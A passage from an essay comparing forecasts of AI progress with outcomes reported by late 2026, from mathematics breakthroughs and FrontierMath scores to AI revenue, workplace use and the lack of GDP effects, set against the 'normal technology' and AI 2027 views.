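Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's capabilities. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd had given it only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

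The forecasts were more accurate for measures closer to the wider economy. The FrontierMath score arrived more than three years before Todd expected it, while revenue reached the superforecasters' figure about five months early. Use at work was higher than most forecasters expected, but still small. Most were right about GDP and employment.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict that pattern, since they expect capability to improve much faster than the economy changes. Hanania also separates capability from economic change in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

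Revenue is better evidence of adoption than a benchmark score, because customers pay for what they use. But $100 billion is half a percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil associates with automating all remote work, and reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight more doublings. Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, not how much more they produce with it.

The absence of large effects on GDP doesn't favour either camp yet. The *AI 2027* camp agreed in the joint statement that the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029, because it expects the economy to change quickly only once AI can do nearly everything people can.
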